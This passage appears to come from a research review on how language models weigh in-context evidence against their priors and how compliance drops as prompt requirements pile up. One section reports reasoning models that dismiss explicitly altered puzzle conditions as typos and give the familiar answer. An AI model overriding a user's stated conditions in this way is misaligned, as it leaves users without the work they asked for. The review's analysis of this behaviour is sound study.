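The study of three-legged birds provides some of the best evidence that demonstrations can overcome a prior in recent models. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, on five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where an object stands relative to another. Of the 1,160 pictures, 650 matched what a model would expect and 510, such as a picture of a diamond-shaped stop sign, contradicted it. The demonstrations included both kinds of picture and, where possible, used each answer equally often, so that a model couldn't improve just by learning which answers were common.

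With 16 demonstrations, the largest model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 percentage points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on the altered pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had only taught the models how to format an answer, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture.

The smaller models improved less, and their gains were not mainly on the altered pictures. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from zero to 16 demonstrations.

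| Task | 8B, altered | 8B, ordinary | 235B, altered | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +8.6 | 0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +6.7 | +3.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +4.8 | +7.5 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | −11.5 | +0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Relative position | −3.4 | +7.8 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The large models already got nearly all the ordinary pictures right, so they had little room to improve. But their accuracy there barely fell, except in counting. A model that had learned only to avoid the usual answer would have done much worse on these pictures.

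Five models from other developers, each with roughly 30 billion parameters, also improved. They gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points over the whole set, which includes ordinary pictures.

To test whether the prior was causing the errors, Wang and colleagues looked for parts of the image representation that decoded to words like "peacock", which favour the usual answer. They then blocked the model from using those parts while it answered, without giving it any demonstrations. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less. Evidently, the model could count legs more accurately than it had been doing, but its knowledge of the animal interfered.

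Demonstrations helped less where counting ability was weak. Among the altered animals, gains were smaller for those with four or five legs. Wang and colleagues then removed the prior by showing 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no count is more usual than another. Demonstrations had no consistent effect, and they lowered accuracy for some counts, such as 10 and 15. Giving a model 16 examples of counting is therefore unlikely to help it much in counting a dozen objects.

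### Facts that contradict memory

A prompt may also contain a fact that contradicts what the model remembers. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football's world champions. A model whose training ended before the 2026 final remembers Argentina as champions, so a user has to tell it that Spain won. Following the context isn't always right, though, because a prompt may contain a false statement that the user would want the model to reject.

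Most of the prompts contained a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, followed by a question about that country's capital. The rest used other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. The experiments covered 31 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the answer in the context, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

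The extra length alone doesn't explain this. Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted a passage about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the context from 29% to 93%. The effect was inconsistent in other model families, and the passage lowered the share by as much as 39 points in one Ministral model. A coherent passage may work better because a whole passage built around a false claim is less likely to be a mistake than a lone false sentence.

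Larger models tended to rely more on what they had memorized, which seems to contradict the finding that larger models are better at following flipped labels. But one false sentence is much weaker evidence than 32 consistent demonstrations. Small models may also follow the context only because they haven't memorized a competing answer. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not recall the author of any of the test books, even without a false statement in the prompt.

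The wording of the question could matter more than anything else. In the standard question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it remembered from training. When the last line began "Of course, the capital of", it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time. "Of course" suggests common knowledge, so the model could be reading the prompt reasonably, but a 95-point change from two words is hard to plan for. Fouilhé and colleagues used plain text without a chat format and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, so assistants in normal use may be less sensitive to wording.

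### Reasoning models and altered problems

Models can read an unusual condition correctly and still ignore it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the clearest cases were well-known puzzles with a small change. One changed the Fibonacci problem, in which a pair of rabbits multiplies, by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model decided that the author must have meant "temporarily infertile" and gave the Fibonacci answer. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated the statement as a typo.

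Jang and colleagues wrote 80 such puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems, and compared models with and without written reasoning. They scored only the attempts in which the model had registered the conditions correctly at the start. Reasoning usually lowered the scores. On the puzzles, Qwen3-235B scored 74.2% without reasoning and 38.5% with it, even though it registered the conditions more often with reasoning (97% of attempts, against 86% without). Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% to 66%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 70% either way. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

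Written reasoning seemed to help models with the requests for odd formats or deliberate mistakes in *Inverse IFEval*, perhaps because those requests didn't resemble a famous problem with a known solution.

Jang and colleagues call one pattern they found "input distrust", where the model treats part of the prompt as a typing or translation error. This can be sensible. Suppose people misstate a famous puzzle by accident one time in a hundred and change it on purpose one time in a thousand. If the two kinds of change look alike, an altered version is ten times as likely to be accidental as deliberate, and solving the original puzzle is what most users would want. But "permanently infertile" is an unlikely slip, and a sentence that rules out the Tower of Hanoi is an even less likely one, so the models were too quick to treat these changes as mistakes.

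Telling the models to follow the prompt as written helped only somewhat. Qwen3-32B scored 33% on altered math competition problems. Three hints telling the model that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions raised this to between 38% and 45%, with margins of error of about seven or eight points. Stopping the reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised the score on the altered problems to 54% but lowered the score on the original problems from 75% to 31%.

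### Rules that stop working

An agent may have to notice for itself that a familiar rule no longer holds. A function in a software library may fail because of a temporary fault, for example, or because a new version has changed how it works. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this problem in a simple text game. A key normally opens a chest four times in five. Sometimes the rule has changed, and then the key never works but a hammer does. If the rule changes with probability v, then after k failures of the key

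p(changed | k failures) = v / [v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ]

For a rule that changes 5% of the time, this is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 9 million games in which a player switched to the hammer with exactly these probabilities. The networks learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, a method widely used to train agents that rewards a model for successful outcomes. In this game, switching pays off once the probability of a change exceeds about 44%. After reinforcement learning, the networks chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two, so they made the better choice more often in both cases.

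The result changed when most players in the training games kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When the games showed a switch after two failures in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning even reduced the hammer's small remaining probability by a quarter to a half. The failures were as strong a sign of a changed rule as before, but the networks had learned from players who ignored them. A language model could similarly disregard some kinds of evidence because the people who wrote its training text did.

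The algorithm compares a group of attempts at each problem, so a run can learn the switch only from groups in which at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict from the starting network how many such groups a run would produce. A run with about 35 of them had an even chance of learning the switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had seemed impossible to learn.

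This might help explain why reasoning models return to familiar solutions, since deliberately altered puzzles are probably rare in their training. That is only a conjecture, because the networks in the main experiments had about 10 million parameters, and Jang and colleagues didn't identify which part of reinforcement learning causes the behaviour they found.

### Finding out why a model doesn't follow the context

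When context fails to change a model's answers, the model may assign the intended task too low a prior probability, lack the ability to do it, or treat the prompt as unreliable. Small changes to the prompt can help the prompt's author identify the cause.

In a classification task, the prompt writer can replace the meaningful labels with arbitrary ones. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned to call positive reviews "A" and negative ones "B" about as easily as the reverse. Models learned both of these mappings faster than flipped labels, where positive reviews are called "negative" and negative ones "positive". If a model can sort reviews into A and B but can't use the flipped labels, it can do the task, and the labels' usual meanings are interfering. The prompt writer can then keep the arbitrary labels and translate them afterwards.

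In Wei and colleagues' tests with the labels "foo" and "bar", the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 8B scored 9.6 percentage points higher than the base version. Instruction tuning had made the model better at learning a new rule from examples, although it made PaLM models worse at following flipped labels. A test with only flipped labels would have suggested that the models had become worse at learning from context.

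If a model also fails with arbitrary labels, it may lack the skill. Bornschein and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to track whether the running total of a string of 20 zeros and ones was odd or even. The task didn't conflict with any familiar meaning, but with 300 examples in the prompt, the model got barely 2% of the strings completely right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got all of them right. Fine-tuning can therefore supply a missing skill as well as overcome a prior, so its success doesn't show which was the problem.

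Distrust is the more likely explanation when the model can do the task and mentions the unusual condition in its reasoning, but then explains it away. More demonstrations may not be necessary in that case, because the author only has to make it implausible that the condition is a mistake. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false capital twice instead of once, Pythia models of every size followed it at least 85% of the time. Repeating the statement adds no information about Poland, but it makes a mistake less likely. The models may instead have been copying a repeated phrase, which is common in small models. For the infertile rabbits, an author could add that a vet had sterilised both of them before the story begins, which is hard to mistake for a typing error.

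## Adding requirements to a long prompt

Premise 4 of the argument for convergence is that the model can carry out the task it has inferred. A single simple instruction seldom tests this. But developers who build products on language models often add a requirement each time an answer disappoints them, until the prompt contains dozens. A model may understand every requirement and still fail to meet them all in one answer.

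From the outside, this looks the same as a failure to infer the task. One way to tell them apart is to ask the model what the rule is before it acts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *ICLWorld*, where six models operated computer applications and a simulated robot under made-up rules, such as which letter case to use in a notification or in what order to stack objects. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of the questions about the robot rules but completed only 20% of the robot tasks.

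The computer tasks are more relevant to someone writing a prompt, because controlling a robot is hard under any rule. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 97% of the easy tasks, where it only had to apply a written rule within one application. It completed 89% when the rule was one part of a longer job, and 59% when the job ran across several applications. For Qwen3.8-Max, the figures were 64%, 30% and 8%. Liu and colleagues graded difficulty by the work involved rather than by the rule, so the work other than applying the rule probably caused most of the decline.

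The model's written reasoning can also show where it went wrong. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sorts failures by the first stage that breaks down: identifying the instructions, resolving a conflict between them, or carrying out a correct decision. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies similar stages to nine models that received conflicting tasks. Eight of them failed most often at the last stage, where the model stated the right choice and then gave a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-9B did this in 81% of its failures. But the count includes only answers that were wrong for both tasks. It leaves out cases where a model did the wrong task correctly, so poor execution looks more common than it is among all failures.

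A third test is to state each requirement alone and then together with others. If a model meets a requirement alone but fails it when the prompt contains eighteen more, the likely cause is the number of requirements or a conflict between them. Meeting it alone rules out the failures seen with the stated coin bias, which models neglected, and with the altered puzzles, where they followed a familiar pattern instead.

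### What a stated requirement gains and costs

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from published prompts, GPT-4o's brainstorming and its analysis of other models' mistakes. A requirement stayed on the list only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. Scripts or a language model then checked the answers.

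Stating a requirement raised compliance with it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and in one case by 93.1. But in 41.1% of the cases where a prompt left a requirement out, the model still met it at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather. In Bayesian terms, the models' priors already favoured a sensible format, so stating it added little information.

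Relying on such defaults is risky if the model may change. When OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another, the new version was 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. Across the updates Yang and colleagues studied, large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

Stating every requirement has a drawback too, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 together, average compliance was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, a fall of up to 19 points. Some requirements conflicted, since making a product description easy to skim may break another rule about formatting. Compliance also fell for requirements with no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies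 and examples" fell by 81.3 points. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may follow 19 requirements more reliably.

Yang and colleagues then let an algorithm choose which requirements to state. It treats each requirement as a switch, on if the prompt states it and off if not, and looks for

r* = argmax f(r)

where r is a setting of all the switches and f(r) is average compliance with every requirement, stated or unstated. Twenty switches have about a million settings. The algorithm, a form of Bayesian optimisation, tried only nine prompts per run and used the earlier results to decide what to try next.

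On prompts with 19 requirements for Llama 3.3 70B, this method raised average compliance by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Compliance rose by 8.7 points for product descriptions, but only 1.9 for code explanations and 0.7 for travel advice. A second method used the same checks for feedback but kept more of the text, reordering and merging related requirements. It raised average compliance by 5.8 points, so better wording helped at least as much as cutting text.

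Both methods need a reliable check for every requirement, and both weight all requirements equally. A travel company would presumably care more about a rule against suggesting dangerous activities than about one about tone. An optimiser that maximises the average could drop the safety rule if the model rarely breaks it, even though a single violation might be serious.

### Meeting every requirement at once

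A model can meet most requirements on average and still break at least one in almost every answer. If it meets each of k requirements with probability r, and its failures are independent, it meets all of them with probability rᵏ. With 19 requirements, it would meet them all in 78% of answers if each rate were 98.7%, but in at most 5% at GPT-4o's average of 85.0%. So a longer list would produce fewer perfect answers even if adding requirements made none of them harder to meet. Each rate also falls as the list grows, which makes perfect answers much rarer.

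Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured both effects in 15 models with up to twelve requirements. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs checked every answer. Averaged over the models, the chance of meeting any one requirement was about 72% when it was the only one and 41% when there were eight. The chance of meeting all eight was 5.7%. This is higher than the less than 0.1% that comes from multiplying eight 41% chances together, because the models differ greatly and a few strong ones probably account for most of the successes.

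GPT-5.5, the best model, met every requirement in more than half of its answers until the prompt had seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six, and twelve of the fifteen models did so at three or fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, whose thresholds are probably higher. Some of the low scores may reflect formatting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, put its answer between the requested tags only 47% of the time. When a model didn't do this, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning.

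Vasileva also gave partial credit, which helps separate misunderstanding from poor execution. A 48-word answer to a prompt that asks for 50 fails the test but scores about 0.96, and a model that hadn't understood the request would be unlikely to come so close. Lengthening the list tended to reduce success most on the requirements with the largest gap between partial credit and full success. Most of these, like a word count, need attention throughout the answer. But avoiding one forbidden word stayed almost as easy with eight or more requirements as it was alone.

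Asking models to plan before writing didn't raise the number of requirements they could handle. Letting them check and revise an answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised it by one or two at most. Planning should have helped more if the models had trouble working out what the prompt meant.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes failures to interference between instructions, while Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent. They may disagree because they studied different prompts. Vasileva's software discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy, including about 98% of those with twelve requirements. A company's prompt isn't screened this way, so it may demand citations, a fixed tone and a strict length limit even though the citations use up the space. Whoever wrote the prompt then has to decide which requirement takes priority, even with a model that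 follows instructions better.

Much longer lists are common in commercial prompts. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules about things like required words and paragraph counts. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that obeyed them all. It made no difference whether the rules were in a list, a table or prose, or whether they were in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the user's message.

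This result may be less bad than it sounds. A model that obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect answer less than 2% of the time. Finding no perfect answers in 160 attempts per model therefore suggests only that each rule was obeyed less than roughly 95% of the time. An answer that obeys 74 of 80 rules might be usable for a marketing email but might not be for a medical form.

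### Measuring instruction capacity

Requirements such as "be concise" and "cite sources" differ in difficulty, so counting them is a crude measure of how demanding a prompt is. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses rules that are as alike as possible. The model has to copy out a text of random words while applying a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. The rules leave almost nothing to interpret, so nearly all the errors are failures to carry them out.

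Kutomanov first tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,958 such prompts. He reported that the model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy under the easiest conditions, at the start of a short text with few words to replace. When every word needed replacing, it could follow 18 or 19.

To calculate these capacities, Kutomanov starts from the log odds of a correct replacement under the easiest conditions, about 18.8, and subtracts an amount for each rule, because each rule makes the list longer and later rules are harder to apply. The capacity is the number of rules at which these amounts add up to the whole margin above the 95% level. But only one rule applies to any given word, so the capacity isn't simply the number of rules at which accuracy falls to 95%. By the published formula, the last rule in a list of 37 lowers the log odds for its own word by about 2.8, leaving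 about 16, which is near certainty. The capacity may be useful for comparing models, but a developer shouldn't read it as the longest list that a model can follow.

A follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), covers seven models. It uses 50% accuracy instead of 95% because the 95% figure depended on the load at which the variation between prompts was estimated.

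| Model | Capacity at 50%, in rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 |

The oldest model has the highest capacity and one of the newest has the lowest, so the measure may not track how well models follow ordinary prompts. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is especially odd because, within the range tested, the number of rules hardly affected how well it applied them. None of the seven is a leading model, and cost is one obstacle to testing those. Kutomanov estimates that a full measurement would cost about $3,800 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,500 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $6 for GPT-4o mini.

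The follow-up gives more detail about the kinds of error a model can make: applying a rule wrongly, losing its place in the text, or changing a word that no rule mentions. As the share of words to replace grew, all seven models lost their place more often and changed more words that they should have left alone. The number of rules had no consistent effect on whether they kept their place. An earlier analysis of GPT-4o mini found unwanted changes even with only one rule, and they were more than twenty times as common as missed replacements. A prompt's author who checks only for broken rules would miss these changes.

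### Instruction files for coding agents

Software developers now widely use long specifications. By early 2026, more than 60,000 public repositories (the folders that hold a project's code) had a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where AI coding agents can read how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark built on popular projects, and 138 new tasks from twelve lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. Four agents attempted each task, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. The table shows averages over the four agents.

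| | No file | File written by a model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | none available |
| Success, new tasks | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Cost per task, SWE-bench Lite | $0.48 | $0.57 | none available |
| Cost per task, new tasks | $0.46 | $0.56 | $0.55 |

No kind of file changed the success rate significantly compared with no file. Some later papers cite an earlier version of the study, which reported that the files did harm, but the current version doesn't support that. Developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones. The 2.4-point gain from developers' files over no file could easily be chance (p = 0.21), though the data are also compatible with a gain of roughly six points.

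The extra cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised it by 20% on one benchmark and 23% on the other, because agents took more steps. They ran more tests, searched more files and, in the two models where Gloaguen and colleagues could measure it, reasoned at greater length. The agents were following the files, but the instructions didn't help them solve the problems. For instance, most model-written files included an overview of the repository, but agents with such a file didn't find the relevant code any sooner.

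Khatri (2026) repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, published in July. Each agent worked with no file, with the whole file in its prompt, or with a set of project notes that it could consult when needed. In those three conditions, the Claude agent passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs, and the GPT agent passed 59%, 57% and 53%. Neither set of differences was significant.

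The study is too small to settle the matter. Its 288 runs cover only 17 tasks from three repositories, and on most tasks an agent either always passed or always failed. Khatri calculates that the study would have missed a true effect of 30 percentage points more than four times in ten. Detecting an effect of 10 points reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagree because each tested a single family of agents, but Gloaguen and colleagues used models from three developers.

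Khatri's reading of the near misses is more useful. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built a whole optimisation step with an error in it. A page of project conventions would not have prevented either mistake. These agents had inferred the task and had most of the information they needed, so their failures fall under premise 4.

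An instruction file might matter more if the agent had no other information. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from an instruction file alone. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, including an overview, descriptions of the functions and steps for rebuilding the library. None of Gemma 4's versions passed all of the original tests, while 13% of GPT-5.4's did. Files with all five kinds of content didn't reliably produce better code than files with fewer. The most useful kind also differed between the models. Gemma 4 partly succeeded most often with function descriptions, while GPT-5.4 fully succeeded most often with rebuilding steps.

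### Requirements spread over a conversation

People who chat with a model often add requirements as they think of them. For an ideal learner with independent pieces of evidence, getting them one at a time would make no difference in the end. But the model answers before it has all the requirements, and its early answers become part of the context for later ones.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse when they received a specification over several turns than when they received the same specification all at once.

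Kutomanov reviews other experiments that suggest some reasons. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test, models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while up to six requirements about the form of the answer accumulated. They met 81% of the requirements in force at the first turn and 64% of those in force at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models could therefore meet many of the requirements they had been missing, and part of their difficulty was finding them in the conversation.

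In SEQUOR, a 2026 test with 50-turn conversations, compliance fell by more than 11% with a single requirement, more than 38% with several, and more than 40% when the requirements arrived one at a time. The length of the conversation and the number of requirements seem to have mattered more in that test than their gradual arrival. However, a language model judged the answers, and such judges can be lenient. In an experiment by Harada and colleagues (2025) with ten instructions per prompt, a judge model found that 66% of answers obeyed all of them, while a program found 21%.

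For someone at the end of a long conversation, the simplest remedy is to copy all the requirements into one final message.

### When a longer specification adds information

Most of these experiments measure how much performance suffers from adding requirements that the model could often have guessed or could have read elsewhere. A longer prompt helps much more when it contains something the model can't learn any other way. Liu and colleagues designed their rules so that nobody could infer them from the goal. No model completed more than 8% of the tasks without the rule, but with it, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82% of the computer tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 76%.

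To show that the models were following the rule and not a habit, Liu and colleagues gave each task three alternative rules that required different actions in the same situation. An agent that always acts the same way can satisfy only one of them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded under all three rules on 38% of the computer tasks, compared with 76% for a single rule. Ordinary unreliability could explain most of that gap, because three independent attempts with a 76% success rate would all succeed only 43% of the time.

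Instruction files for coding agents also become more useful when they are the only documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the repositories and reran three of their four agents. Under these conditions, files written by models improved success by 2.7% on average. Normally, these files mostly repeat what an agent can find in the project's own documentation.

Benchmark scores also leave out much of what developers want from such a file. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than once per hundred tasks otherwise. A team that has settled on uv would count this as a success, but tests of whether the code works don't measure it.

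Khatri found a similar effect in a project whose file warns that the complete set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the complete set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and took about a quarter less time with the file. This result comes from only five tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned. Still, the warning gives an agent a fact it could otherwise learn only by waiting for the tests to finish.
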